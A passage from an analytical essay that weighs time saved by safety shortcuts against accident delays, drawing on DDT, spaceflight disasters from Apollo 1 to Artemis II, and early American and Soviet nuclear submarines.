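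Evidence of harm to people is weaker and has taken longer to emerge. Researchers in California measured DDT in blood samples taken from pregnant women around 1960. In 2007 they reported that among women who had been under 14 when DDT came into wide use, those with high levels were about five times as likely to get breast cancer before 50. In 2015 they found nearly four times the risk among daughters whose mothers had high levels. Each study had little more than a hundred cases, and most studies that measured DDT in adult women had found no clear link to breast cancer. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified DDT as probably carcinogenic.

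New evidence has also come from the seabed near Los Angeles. The largest American manufacturer of DDT opened a plant nearby in 1947. The plant released DDT through the sewers, and contractors dumped its waste at sea. A sonar survey in 2021 found about 27,000 barrel-like objects in deep water. Later work suggested that contractors had poured much of the DDT waste straight into the ocean, and in 2025 researchers reported that some barrels had held caustic alkaline waste, not the DDT many people had assumed. DDT did contaminate the area, and California condors that feed on dead sea lions along the coast have laid thin-shelled eggs this century.

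### Which decision did the harm?

| | DDT, millions of pounds |
|---|---|
| American production in 1944 | 10 |
| British production during the war | About 16 |
| American use in 1959 | About 80 |
| American use in the 30 years before the ban | About 1,350 |
| World use, 1940 to 1980 | At least 4,000 |

If American factories made four times as much DDT in 1945 as in 1944, the two countries' wartime production would come to about 66 million pounds. That is less than Americans used in 1959 alone and under 2% of the world total given in EBSCO's *Dichloro-diphenyl-trichloroethane (DDT)*.

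The weight of DDT used is only a rough guide to harm, but where people used it widens the contrast between wartime and postwar use. Much of the wartime supply went onto clothes and walls, although aircraft sprayed some whole islands. After the war, farmers spread it over the same fields year after year. Nearly all the damage to birds of prey therefore came from the postwar decision to use DDT on farms.

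The war did make that decision more likely. Wartime spending built the factories, and the war left behind cheap aircraft for spraying and made DDT famous. That is a good argument for blaming the exaggerated publicity about Naples, but not the dusting itself, because the government could have protected refugees with DDT and still restricted its use on farms.

Whether officials should have known better in 1945 depends on their alternatives. It would have been unreasonable to expect them to ban civilian sales until the science was complete. Nobody then had a reason to suspect that DDT would thin eggshells, and another year or two of tests would probably have missed the problem, much as longer trials would have missed the rare side effects of COVID-19 vaccines. With a ban, many farmers would also have kept using lead arsenate, which is poisonous and persistent too.

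Officials could have taken a middle course by limiting DDT doses, keeping spray away from water, allowing farm use in a few areas first and paying for studies of repeated spraying. Their own wildlife scientists had recommended most of these measures. These limits would have done little harm, because the war was over and farmers already had other insecticides. American law gave regulators little power to keep a pesticide off the market, so part of the fault lies with Congress. Releasing DDT with only a warning was a poor decision given what people knew in 1945, even though nobody could have predicted the form the worst harm would take.

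The decision also became harder to defend over time. By the late 1950s, biologists had found robins dying after eating earthworms from beneath sprayed elms, and American use of DDT was still rising. A verdict based only on 1945 excuses the officials and companies that kept promoting heavy use in later years.

### Malaria and the cost of restrictions

DDT's defenders reply that it saved a vast number of people from malaria. DDT sprayed on the inside walls of houses kills or repels mosquitoes for months. Malaria cases in Sri Lanka fell from nearly three million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, and DDT was a large part of the reason.

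The total is much harder to estimate, though a figure in the tens of millions is plausible. In 1970 the US National Academy of Sciences said that DDT had prevented 500 million malaria deaths in little more than two decades. This can't be right, because it implies over 20 million deaths avoided each year, and malaria had been killing perhaps three million people a year before the spraying began. The United States gained less than people often suppose, because malaria there had already reached historic lows by the early 1940s.

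The 1972 DDT ban exempted public health uses and exports, though some critics of the environmental movement blame it for millions of later malaria deaths. American exports had already halved between 1970 and 1972, before the ban took effect. Sri Lanka's government cut back spraying because malaria had almost disappeared, and the disease returned in the late 1960s. When spraying resumed, mosquitoes were becoming resistant, and the country eventually switched to another insecticide.

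South Africa is better evidence for the critics. It stopped using DDT for malaria control in 1996 and replaced it with pyrethroids, synthetic relatives of pyrethrum. A mosquito species that could survive them soon returned, and malaria cases rose to about 64,000 in 2000. The government brought DDT back that year and cases fell sharply, though better drugs arrived at about the same time. Withdrawing DDT very probably caused deaths. Donor pressure to stop using DDT may have had similar effects in other countries, but nobody has a reliable count.

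The international treaty on persistent pollutants, in force since 2004, still allows DDT for malaria control. EPA's *DDT* describes the chemical as one of 12 insecticides that the World Health Organization recommends for indoor spraying, and says that countries should keep it out of farming. Indoor spraying uses far less DDT than farming did, and keeping it off crops also helps it stay effective against malaria. In Central America, heavy spraying of cotton bred resistant mosquitoes in the surrounding countryside, so unrestricted farm use probably led to some deaths that DDT could have prevented.

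## Accident inquiries and schedules: spaceflight

DDT's worst damage took twenty years to come to light, but when a spacecraft fails, it usually does so within minutes and in front of the people who built it. An inquiry then collects the wreckage, the test records and the letters that managers ignored. The record also shows how long the programme stopped, so readers can compare the time lost to a shortcut with the time it was meant to save.

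The table makes this comparison for four failures. The delays are on record, but the savings are estimates.

| Failure | Shortcut | Time it could save | Delay before the next flight | Break-even accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1, 1967 | Testing with a crew before clearing the cabin of flammable material | 2 days to 4 weeks | 21 months | 0.3% to 4% |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Flying a cosmonaut before any uncrewed flight had succeeded | About 2 months | 18 months | 11% |
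| N1 moon rocket, 1969 | Launching without firing the whole first stage on the ground | Perhaps a year | 24 months | 50% |
| Challenger, 1986 | Launching in unusual cold | A few days | 32 months | Under 1% |

If the chance of failure was above the figure in the last column, the shortcut lost time on average, even without counting the deaths. Like the earlier worked example, this assumes that the careful course would have prevented the failure.

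### Apollo 1

In 1961 President Kennedy promised to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. By January 1967 NASA had less than three years left and had not yet flown a crew in an Apollo spacecraft. On January 27 a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee while they were rehearsing a countdown in their command module, the crew's cabin, on top of an unfuelled rocket.

NASA's *55 Years Ago* summarises the review board's findings. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure and too much flammable material. The innermost hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. Because the rocket had no fuel, NASA had classed the test as non-hazardous, and its safety organisations had not reviewed it.

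Not all of this came from haste. NASA used pure oxygen in space because a mixture of gases needed a heavier cabin and more complicated equipment. It adopted pure oxygen on the ground too after nitrogen leaked into a test pilot's oxygen supply in 1960 and he passed out. Smithsonian magazine's *Apollo's Worst Day* adds that technicians had tested the cabin's Velcro and nylon netting in oxygen, but only at the low pressure used in space. They burned at least twice as fast at launch-pad pressure.

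Haste had more to do with NASA's failure to deal with flammable material in the spacecraft. In August 1966 Joe Shea, who managed the spacecraft, ordered a clean-up of the material, but technicians later added more. In October a General Electric executive warned him that the first fire in a spacecraft "may well be fatal". Shea's deputy took seven weeks to look into the warning because of what he called more significant problems, then reported that the hazard was low. NASA had scheduled an inspection of the cabin for January 29, two days after the fire. Shea later said that the clean-up only had to be finished by launch.

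In NASA's *Apollo 1 Fire* (2019), a panel discussion among Apollo veterans, the engineer Gary Johnson recalls a near miss almost a year earlier, when the cabin's life-support equipment caught fire, also in pure oxygen. NASA classified the report, and Johnson never saw the final version even though he had helped to investigate.

Waiting for the inspection would have taken two days. Compared with a 21-month stoppage, that delay was worthwhile if it removed a risk of more than 0.3%, and a four-week clean-up was worthwhile if it removed a risk of more than about 4%. NASA had no good reason to think the risk was that low. Sixteen crews had flown safely in its earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules, which also used pure oxygen on the pad. But sixteen successes in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above 17%, and Apollo's cabin was nearly six times the size of Mercury's.

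Invention & Technology's *Fire In The Cockpit!* reports that NASA had planned to run the rehearsal without a crew first but skipped that step. This shortcut is harder to judge, because an empty cabin might not have caught fire. The board never identified the ignition source for certain, and Johnson thinks an astronaut's foot could have damaged the exposed wiring.

The veterans disagree about the schedule's effects. Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on the review board, denied that the deadline had contributed to the accident. Walter Cunningham, who trained as a backup for the flight, recalled that the schedule had made it increasingly hard to get problems fixed. Both could be partly right, since a deadline can help a programme as a whole while leaving too little time for particular repairs.

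### How much of the delay came from the fire

The next crew flew in October 1968, on Apollo 7, 21 months after the fire. The Moon landing also needed the Saturn V rocket and the lunar module, the craft that would carry two astronauts down to the surface, and both were late, so the fire can't be said to have delayed the landing by 21 months. The first Saturn V flew in November 1967, and no crew flew a lunar module until March 1969. The fire caused some of this delay, because NASA applied its new rules on flammable materials to the lunar module.

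Blaming the fire for less of the delay doesn't help the case for hurrying. If the fire delayed the landing by only six months, the break-even probability for a four-week shortcut seems to rise from 4% to 15%. But if the programme was going to wait for the lunar module anyway, finishing the command module four weeks early would not have brought the landing forward. The shortcut could then have delayed the landing by six months but not sped it up, so any added risk was too much.

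### Did the fire save the programme?

Many people who worked on Apollo thought the fire had made the landing possible. Deke Slayton, who managed the astronauts, said NASA might never have reached the Moon without it, because the investigation uncovered "a whole barrel of snakes". Cunningham thought the three deaths had allowed NASA to land on schedule.

They had good evidence. After the fire, inspectors found 1,407 errors in a second command module that had passed its quality inspection before the fire. NASA made about a thousand changes to the spacecraft, including a hatch that opened outwards in seconds and a cabin atmosphere with 40% nitrogen on the launch pad. It replaced Shea with George Low, whom several veterans credit with rescuing the programme. Glynn Lunney, a flight director, said that the organisation had been clumsy for almost six years and that it took the fire to straighten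 it out.

These benefits do not justify the shortcut, because they came from inspection, redesign and better management, none of which required a fire. NASA could have started that work in the autumn of 1965, when its own investigators sharply criticised the company building the command module. The fire should therefore be compared with a programme that found the faults before anyone died. Slayton compared it instead with the same faults appearing on the way to the Moon. He was probably right that a fire on the ground was better for the programme, since investigators could take the burnt cabin apart piece by piece.

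A defender could reply that this careful programme was never a real possibility, because NASA ignored every warning until there was a disaster. Similarly, officials ordered major changes to the Liberty ships only after the Schenectady broke in two in front of a city. Large organisations may well behave this way, but NASA ignored the warnings partly because it was in a hurry, as Shea's deputy more or less admitted. The argument that the fire saved Apollo also depends on Congress having kept the programme going, and Lunney remembers talk in Washington of cancelling it after the fire.

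### Soyuz 1

Three months after the Apollo fire, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov on the first crewed flight of its Soyuz spacecraft. No cosmonaut had flown for two years, while American crews had completed ten Gemini missions. Soviet leaders wanted a success in time for May Day.

All three uncrewed Soyuz tests had failed, according to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*. The first craft could not point itself correctly for re-entry and was lost. The second blew up with its launch pad. The third came down with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake, and RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning* says a crew aboard would certainly have died. Most of the designers still recommended going straight to a crewed flight.

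Komarov took off on April 23, 1967. One of his two solar panels failed to open, a sensor he needed for steering stopped working, and controllers cancelled the launch of a second craft that was due to dock with his. When he returned the next day, his main parachute jammed and the reserve became tangled. The capsule hit the ground at 144 km/h.

Another uncrewed flight would have taken about two months, roughly the gap between the second and third tests. Skipping it saved time on average only if the chance of a disaster was below 11%. The designers had corrected the faults they knew about, so a fourth failure was not certain after the first three. But it is hard to justify putting the risk below 11% for a spacecraft that had never completed a flight.

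Another uncrewed test flight would probably have exposed the fatal fault. The official finding, according to The Space Review, was that cabin pressure had squeezed the parachute's container out of shape. At least four drop tests had not revealed this. The earlier uncrewed flights could not have revealed it either, because two of the craft never made it back through the atmosphere and the hole in the third had let the pressure equalise. Some engineers blamed a manufacturing error instead. Either way, the second Soyuz had the same defect, so flying it empty would very likely have led to the same crash without killing anyone.

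That crash would also have forced a redesign, so it is unfair to blame the whole 18-month delay on the decision to put a cosmonaut aboard. If the decision added only six months, the break-even probability was 33%, which is still low for a craft with this record.

One of the many legends about Soyuz 1 is also about a memo, in which engineers helped by Yuri Gagarin listed 203 faults and which nobody dared to show the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The story rests mainly on the late recollections of a former KGB officer. The Space Review gives a different number, with better evidence, reporting that on April 14 technical managers told the commission in charge of the flight about at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft. So the officials who approved the launch had heard about many of the problems. But a count of faults is a poor measure of danger, since NASA's engineers found nearly 20,000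 failures, errors and omissions in the Apollo 1 command module, most of them trivial.

Komarov speaks calmly in recordings of the flight, and there is no evidence for the story that he died cursing the engineers. RussianSpaceWeb could not confirm that a senior official had threatened him to make him fly. The chief designer's notes describe Komarov pressing for an early crewed mission. The best evidence of doubt is the diary of Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training. In March he told government officials that he had full confidence in the flight. On April 15, eight days before launch, he wrote in his diary that he did not have full confidence in it but saw no strong enough reason to object.

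### The N1 moon rocket

The N1 was the Soviet counterpart of the Saturn V. Its first stage had 30 engines, and nobody fired them all together before the first launch. New Space Economy attributes this to a weight-saving design in which small explosive charges operated the engine valves. Each valve could be used only once, so a stage fired on the ground could not then fly as it was.

On February 21, 1969, all 30 engines of the Soviet N1 moon rocket shut down about 70 seconds into its first flight, according to Popular Science's *This Rocket Failed to Put Soviets on the Moon*. In July, a second N1 fell back and destroyed its launch pad, and the third did not fly until June 1971. Air & Space records that all four launches, the last of them in November 1972, ended in failure. The Soviet Union then abandoned the rocket.

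daviddarling.info's *N-1* calls the first launch a huge gamble, taken in a desperate attempt to reach the Moon first. It was less foolish than it looks. Building a stand for the whole stage might have taken a year, so skipping it saved time on average unless the chance of a long stoppage was above about 50%. And with the Americans likely to land in 1969, spending that year on a test stand would almost certainly have meant coming second. If being first was all that mattered, a long shot was better than no chance. But it was a very long shot, because the Soviet lunar lander was not ready either.

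This defence does not apply to the last two launches. The Apollo 11 landing in July 1969 ended the race that had been the reason for skipping a full ground firing, but the Soviet Union still launched two more N1s without one.

A test stand would not have solved all of the programme's problems. The third rocket spun out of control, apparently because of the way exhaust and air flowed around its base in flight, which a stand would probably not have reproduced. The programme was also short of money, and the N1 had no firm mission for at least its first year, according to Smithsonian magazine. The Soviet Union kept the failures secret for about two decades, so much of the evidence comes from memoirs. Chertok (2011), a senior Soviet designer, wrote one of the most detailed, *Rockets and People*, and warns in it that he is not writing as a historian.

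### Challenger

By the mid-1980s NASA was trying to build up to 24 space shuttle flights a year. Two booster rockets helped lift each shuttle, and rubber rings sealed the joints between their segments. Hot gas had damaged some of these rings on earlier flights. Cold made the rubber stiff and slow to seal a gap, and January 28, 1986 was forecast to be far colder than any previous launch day. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The air was about 36°F (2°C) at launch. A seal failed, and the crew of seven died.

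Warmer weather was probably days away, and waiting three days was worth it if it reduced the chance of an accident by more than about 0.3 percentage points. In 1989 three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, used data from before the accident to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. They knew by then which part had failed, which makes such an analysis much easier. But Thiokol's engineers had raised the same problem the night before the launch, and waiting would still have been worth it even if the statisticians had overestimated the reduction in risk by a factor of thirty.

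NASA had a reason to protect its schedule. Two spacecraft bound for Jupiter, Galileo and Ulysses, had to launch during a short period in May 1986 or wait more than a year. A delay of a few days in January would have threatened those dates only slightly. After the accident, Galileo launched in October 1989 and Ulysses in October 1990.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She argues that they had gradually come to regard damaged seals as normal, and that they followed their own rules in approving the launch. People in the near-miss experiments treated lucky escapes in much the same way. Smithsonian magazine describes the same reasoning before the Apollo fire, when managers took years without a fire as proof of safety. If Vaughan is right, the Challenger managers deserve less blame than if they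 had gambled deliberately. But they could have known that launching was more dangerous than waiting, because their own experts had told them. Launching in the cold was a very bad bet even if judged only by the time it could save.

### All-up testing

NASA also moved fast in ways that worked. In 1963 George Mueller, the new head of its human spaceflight programme, ordered a study that put the odds of a Moon landing by the end of the decade at 1 in 10 and estimated that NASA could not attempt one at acceptable risk until late 1971. Rocket engineers normally flew a new first stage by itself, then added the second, then the third. Mueller ordered them to fly the complete Saturn V from the start, which became known as all-up testing. Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket's development, thought the idea sounded reckless, but later said that NASA could not have landed as early as 1969 without it.

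The first complete Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967. Luck helped, but the decision was sound for two reasons. The early flights carried no crew, so a failure would have meant losing a rocket and some months of work. And NASA still fired each stage on the ground before it flew, which the N1's builders did not do. If all-up testing saved at least a year, and losing the first rocket would have delayed the program by less than that, the policy would have saved time overall even if that rocket had been certain to fail.

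Mueller also argued that NASA could never afford enough flights to prove the rocket's reliability by repetition. He was right, because a few successful flights are weak evidence of reliability, just as sixteen safe flights were weak evidence that pure oxygen was safe. Flying all the stages together gave engineers more information from each launch.

However, Invention & Technology links the same policy to the Apollo fire, because NASA was following its spirit when it skipped the uncrewed rehearsal. Combining tests saved time at little risk to life when nobody was on board, but with a crew sealed in the cabin, any fault that an uncrewed rehearsal might have found could kill them.

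### Apollo 8

In August 1968 the lunar module for the next mission was running late. Low proposed sending Apollo 8 to orbit the Moon without one. It would be only the second crewed Apollo flight and the first crewed launch of a Saturn V. On its previous flight, in April, the rocket had vibrated heavily, two of its second-stage engines had shut down early, and its third stage had failed to restart.

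NASA took serious precautions. Engineers traced the rocket's faults and tested the repairs on the ground. Managers waited for Apollo 7 to succeed before committing to lunar orbit. The spacecraft followed a path that would swing it back towards Earth if its engine failed on the way out. It launched on December 21 and returned safely.

The Apollo 8 crew still depended on luck more than later crews did. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and the three astronauts survived by using their lunar module's engine, power and oxygen. The same explosion on Apollo 8 would have killed everyone aboard. Cunningham recalls that, even after the fire, astronauts generally expected to lose at least one Apollo crew. If each of the eleven crewed flights carried a 6% risk of losing its crew, the chance of losing none was about 50%. Apollo's record after the fire is therefore consistent with flights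 as dangerous as the astronauts believed.

Apollo 8 probably brought the landing forward by two or three months, because crews and controllers practised navigating around the Moon while the lunar module was still behind schedule. The landing came five months before Kennedy's deadline, so NASA could have met it without the time saved. Its managers could not have known that in August 1968, when one more failure might have used up all the spare time. Apollo 8 was a reasonable gamble for anyone who thought meeting the deadline was worth risking three lives. It is harder to defend than all-up testing, which put no crew in danger.

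### Artemis II, before and after

In 2022 NASA's Artemis I mission sent the new Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew. Orion's heat shield chars during re-entry to protect the cabin, but chunks broke away in more than 100 places. NASA's inspector general warned that the same problem on a later mission could cause the loss of the vehicle or crew, according to Smithsonian magazine's *NASA's Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places*.

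NASA concluded that gas trapped in the shield had cracked it. The agency considered fitting a new shield made of more porous material, but kept the existing design for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts. It chose a steeper re-entry so that the capsule would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the damage.

Experts disagreed about this before the flight. Charles Camarda, an engineer and former astronaut, objected that NASA had not first tried the new path without a crew, as Scientific American reported. He said NASA did not fully understand the cracking, and compared the plan to Russian roulette. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had helped review the damage and defended the agency's work. According to *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*, two members of a review team at first opposed flying the shield, but all of the team's conclusions were eventually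 unanimous. Berger (2026), in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?*, reported that NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, held a final review in January 2026 and declared "full confidence" in the shield. Camarda attended the review and was still outraged. In Behind the Black's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned*, he says he saw the same behaviour that had led to the Challenger accident.

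Artemis II splashed down safely on April 10, 2026. Fortune (2026) headed its account of the decision "It paid off". But the safe landing was weak evidence that the risk had been low, since Artemis I had also landed intact despite its damage. Suppose an observer thought two estimates equally likely: NASA's view, taken as a risk of 1 in 200, and Camarda's comparison, taken literally as a risk of 1 in 6. The safe landing should have raised the observer's confidence in NASA's view only from 50% to about 54%.

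The shield's condition was much better evidence. NASA (2026) said soon after the flight that the shield had lost much less material than before and that its performance matched ground tests. In September Paul Hill, a member of NASA's independent safety panel, reported about nine damaged places, according to *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026). In October NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the result. If such a large improvement was four times as likely under NASA's explanation as under its critics' view, the observer's confidence should have risen to about 83%. However, Hill had also led the review team that backed the decision before the flight.

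The steeper path also cut the distance Orion could travel after entering the atmosphere, from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775. That left fewer places to land if the weather turned bad. NASA is switching to the more porous material for Artemis III.

On the evidence so far, the engineering judgement was probably right. Comparing delays can't settle the separate question of whether the risk was worth taking. If a new shield would have taken a year, and an accident would have stopped flights for 32 months as Challenger did, the expected delays would have been equal at an accident probability of almost 40%, a risk no one would accept for four people flying around the Moon just to save a year.

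### What accident inquiries leave out

Investigators start from a failure and work backwards, which makes the cause look more obvious than it was. After the Apollo fire, the *New York Times* wrote that a high school chemistry student would have recognised the danger. General Electric's letter now looks prophetic, but in the autumn of 1966 Shea was also dealing with life-support equipment that had caught fire and fuel tanks that might explode. Investigators naturally looked for warnings about cabin fires and had much less reason to count warnings about dangers that never materialised.

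Looking only for people who predicted the actual failure can mislead an inquiry. Three officials are known to have objected to the launch of Soyuz 1, and at least one of them was worried about the heat shield. They were right that the spacecraft was not ready, but none of them suspected the parachute, which was what failed, so such a search would have found nobody.

Shortcuts that end well rarely lead to an inquiry. In 1964 the Soviet Union squeezed three cosmonauts into a Voskhod capsule, without spacesuits or any means of escape during launch, so that it could fly a crew of three before the Americans flew two. Komarov commanded that mission and came home safely. The Space Review suggests that the planners of Soyuz 1 hoped for the same luck. NASA put two astronauts on the shuttle's first flight in 1981. Decades later, its analysts estimated that the earliest shuttle flights had carried about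 a one in ten chance of disaster.

Leaving out the uneventful cases can also hide a danger. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers looked at the seven flights on which seals had been damaged, and temperature did not seem to matter much. They did not plot the 17 flights with undamaged seals. The pattern is clear across all 24 flights, with damage on all four of the coldest but only three of the 20 warmer ones.

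## Comparing two programmes: American and Soviet nuclear submarines

An accident inquiry can show what went wrong in one programme, but not when a more careful programme would have finished. Occasionally two countries build the same kind of machine within a few years of each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear submarines, and each programme gives a rough idea of what the other might have done differently. The American programme was unusually strict about quality and still put a submarine to sea first, in January 1955. The Soviet programme followed three and a half years later and had a long series of reactor accidents.

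### From an assignment to a submarine

Submarines in 1948 were mostly surface ships that could dive for a while. Their diesel engines needed air, and deep underwater the best could manage about 10 knots for an hour on batteries, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A reactor needs no air, so a nuclear submarine could stay down for weeks.

Captain Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, studied reactors with a small Navy team in 1946 and took charge of the Navy's nuclear propulsion work in 1948. That year, the Navy told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled American reactors, that a nuclear submarine was possible by the mid-1950s. Builders started a land-based prototype in Idaho in 1950, and the Electric Boat shipyard in Connecticut began assembling the submarine, USS Nautilus, in June 1952. The prototype first produced power on May 31, 1953. Nautilus went to sea on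 nuclear power on January 17, 1955, about when the Navy had predicted.

### Where the time came from

Rickover saved time partly by choosing a water-cooled reactor that was worse on paper, a "third best" product in Watson-Watt's sense. Liquid sodium carries heat very well and would have made steam hot enough for modern turbines, but it burns in air, and almost every piece of equipment would have had to be newly developed. Ordinary water had to be kept under high pressure to stop it boiling, and it gave such poor steam that turbine makers went back to designs about twenty years old. The plant was also bulky, and the hull grew from a planned 18 feet across to about 30. But industry had decades of experience with hot water, and small leaks did little harm.

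A second company developed a sodium reactor as a backup. The Navy put it in the next submarine, Seawolf, but later abandoned it as unsuccessful. Both reactors came from Rickover's organisation, so the contrast is decent evidence that the simpler type was the right choice.

Rickover also skipped steps. Engineers normally tested a principle, then a small prototype, then a demonstration plant before building at full size. Idaho National Laboratory's *Neutrons* (2024) describes how he went straight to a full-scale plant inside a replica of the submarine's hull. Some of his engineers wanted to spread the machinery over a large floor, where they could reach it easily, but they would have had to redesign everything later to fit a submarine. Rickover was so strict about matching the real ship that he ordered a coffee maker out of the replica.

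The Navy ordered the submarine's plant in 1951, before the prototype had run. The Naval Institute estimates that waiting would have added two years, which is about the gap between that order and the prototype's first long run at high power. This was concurrency, as with the B-29, but the two plants were almost identical, so when engineers found a fault in the prototype in Idaho, they could correct it at the same place in the submarine in Connecticut. The risk was mainly financial, because nobody would go to sea with the reactor until the prototype had run on land.

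Rickover did not cut testing to save time. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) reports that engineers kept samples of fuel and metal in a special test reactor until they had absorbed a ship's lifetime of radiation. Nobody knew how radioactive the cooling water would become as it passed the core, so engineers pumped water through the test reactor and measured it before designing the crew's shielding. The Navy mounted vital equipment in an old submarine and subjected it to battle-like shocks. When the prototype started, operators raised its power in steps of 5% and analysed the whole plant after each.

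Contractors had little freedom to cut corners. Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Commission, so he could direct money and work through either. The submarine officer Edward Beach writes in a foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990) that Rickover kept representatives at shipyards and factories who sent him private weekly reports. The crew spent a year studying mathematics, physics and reactor engineering, then helped to start the prototype.

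Rickover still pushed for early delivery. In late 1952, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Nuclear Navy* (1974), he pressed Electric Boat to finish five months early, and the yard offered four. The admiral responsible for shipbuilding, who found that the Navy's own deliveries might already be six months late, authorised overtime, moved other submarines' work to other yards and banned design changes unless the ship's safe operation required them. Hewlett and Duncan were government historians, and Rickover had suggested the book and opened his files to them. They kept control of their conclusions, but this episode is more convincing than their praise because it shows him pushing a schedule that others thought unrealistic.

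### The wrong pipe

In September 1954 a 1.5-inch steam pipe burst on Nautilus during dockside tests. The design called for seamless pipe, but this one had a welded seam and was too weak for the pressure. TIME's *Pipe Trouble* reported that Electric Boat had mixed the two kinds of pipe in its warehouses, in Nautilus and in the unfinished Seawolf.

Henry Nardone, a Navy project officer on Nautilus, recalled in the U.S. Navy's *USS Nautilus Plankowner Shares Experience Working on Boat, with Rickover* (2014) that nobody could tell the bad pipes from the good ones without destroying them. Workers therefore replaced every pipe in the engine room with new seamless ones. At the time, the Navy more cautiously announced "extensive replacement" and a delay of at least three months, in a statement reprinted by the blog theleansubmariner.

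According to an engineer's account published by the Naval Submarine League, the job took almost four months and $4 million, with crews working 21 shifts a week. The cost was about 7% of the ship's reported price of $55 million. The Navy had expected to begin trials in late October, so Nautilus went to sea about twelve weeks late. Shipyards and pipe makers also changed how they marked and handled pipe.

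Nobody can know whether another pipe would have burst. If one had failed underwater, the steam could have scalded the engine-room crew and left the submarine without its main engines. If such an accident would have stopped the programme for 18 months, as the Soyuz 1 crash stopped the Soviet crewed space programme, then replacing the pipes saved time on average as long as it reduced the chance of one by more than about 17 percentage points. One pipe had already burst before the submarine left the dock, and an unknown number of others had the same fault, so the risk over years of service could easily have been higher than that. The lives of the hundred or so men aboard strengthen the case for replacing the pipes.

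However, the episode was only a partial success for Rickover's methods. His inspectors had missed the mix-up, and the Navy learned of it from a near miss that happened to occur at the dock. Electric Boat was also working to the accelerated schedule he had demanded, which may have contributed. The programme did much better in its response, treating one small failure as evidence about every pipe from the same warehouses.

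### The long run in Idaho

Rickover had taken a very different attitude to leaks a year earlier. In June 1953 engineers planned to run the prototype for 24 hours, long enough to collect the physics data they needed. Rickover extended the test to about 100 hours to simulate a submerged Atlantic crossing, and the crew plotted their imaginary progress on a chart.

The run went well for 60 hours. Then the generators began having problems, the reactor's instruments became erratic and a pump that cooled the core began to whine. At the 65th hour, a tube failed in the condenser, which turns used steam back into water. Westinghouse's manager at the plant and Rickover's senior staff in Washington advised stopping. Rickover refused. If the plant had such a serious limitation, he said, "now is the time to find out". The run lasted 96 hours in all, though Idaho National Laboratory says the crew had to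 cut power to half for part of it.

Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. Hewlett and Duncan say that those who wanted to stop were worried about the steam machinery and that the reactor was running well. Commander Edwin Kintner, Rickover's representative at the site, described more serious fears in a 1959 article excerpted in Old Salt Blog's *The Nautilus at 60*. The crews could not be sure what was happening in the core, and they feared that deposits on the fuel might make it overheat. A later inspection found no such deposits. Kintner's account is the better guide to how the decision looked at the time, because Hewlett and Duncan wrote twenty years later, when everyone knew the reactor had been fine.

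Rickover could have stopped, repaired the condenser and started again, perhaps two weeks later. The best defence of his decision to continue is that a prototype exists to reveal faults, and that a desert is a much better place to find them than the bottom of the Atlantic. But an accident might have made a nuclear navy politically impossible, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Even if an accident had delayed the programme by only two years, continuing saved time on average only if the chance of an accident was below about 2%, and nobody could have been confident of that with erratic instruments.

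Rickover had other reasons to want a quick success. Sceptics doubted that a reactor could run for long. He had also been rejected for promotion twice, and a board was due to consider him again within two weeks. A third rejection would have ended his naval career and perhaps weakened the programme. These reasons make the gamble more understandable, but it still looks like a poor bet. Rickover himself said they must have had a horseshoe around their necks, and Kintner found it humbling that every unknown had turned out in their favour.

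### The Soviet boats and K-19

Stalin approved a nuclear submarine in September 1952, and the first Soviet boat, K-3, ran on nuclear power a little under six years later, in July 1958. Rickover's team had taken between six and seven years. The Soviet engineers also used pressurised water and built a prototype on land, but from 1955 they had the advantage of knowing that a nuclear submarine would work.

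The programmes differed more in how they moved into production. Polmar reports in *Soviet Nuclear Submarines* that the Soviet Union put three classes with the same type of reactor plant into production almost at once, whereas the United States first built several single boats and one small class. A weakness in the Soviet plant would therefore affect many submarines before crews had much experience running it.

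The first warning came in October 1960, when a large leak aboard K-8 released radioactive gas and gave 13 of the crew high doses, according to *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, a survey for the Nordic countries by the Danish nuclear engineer Ølgaard (1996). One source says the crew had to improvise an emergency supply of cooling water.

K-19, the first Soviet nuclear submarine with ballistic missiles, had a worse accident nine months later. On July 4, 1961, while it was in the North Atlantic, a pipe connected to one of its two reactors cracked and the cooling water began to escape. The reactor shut itself down, but radioactive material in the fuel of a shut-down reactor still produces heat, at 6% to 7% of the previous power at first and about 0.5% after a day. Without cooling, the remaining water boils away and the fuel can melt.

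The fuel reached about 800°C. Teams of three welded a new cooling line from the drinking water system, working for five to ten minutes at a time in gas masks and raincoats. The line worked, but several of the men received far more than a lethal dose of radiation. A Russian source cited by Ølgaard says seven died within ten days and an officer three months later. Defense Media Network's *Underway on Nuclear Power* gives 14 deaths, and other Western sources give 22 or 30. Eight is the best-documented figure, and the higher ones may include later deaths from other causes.

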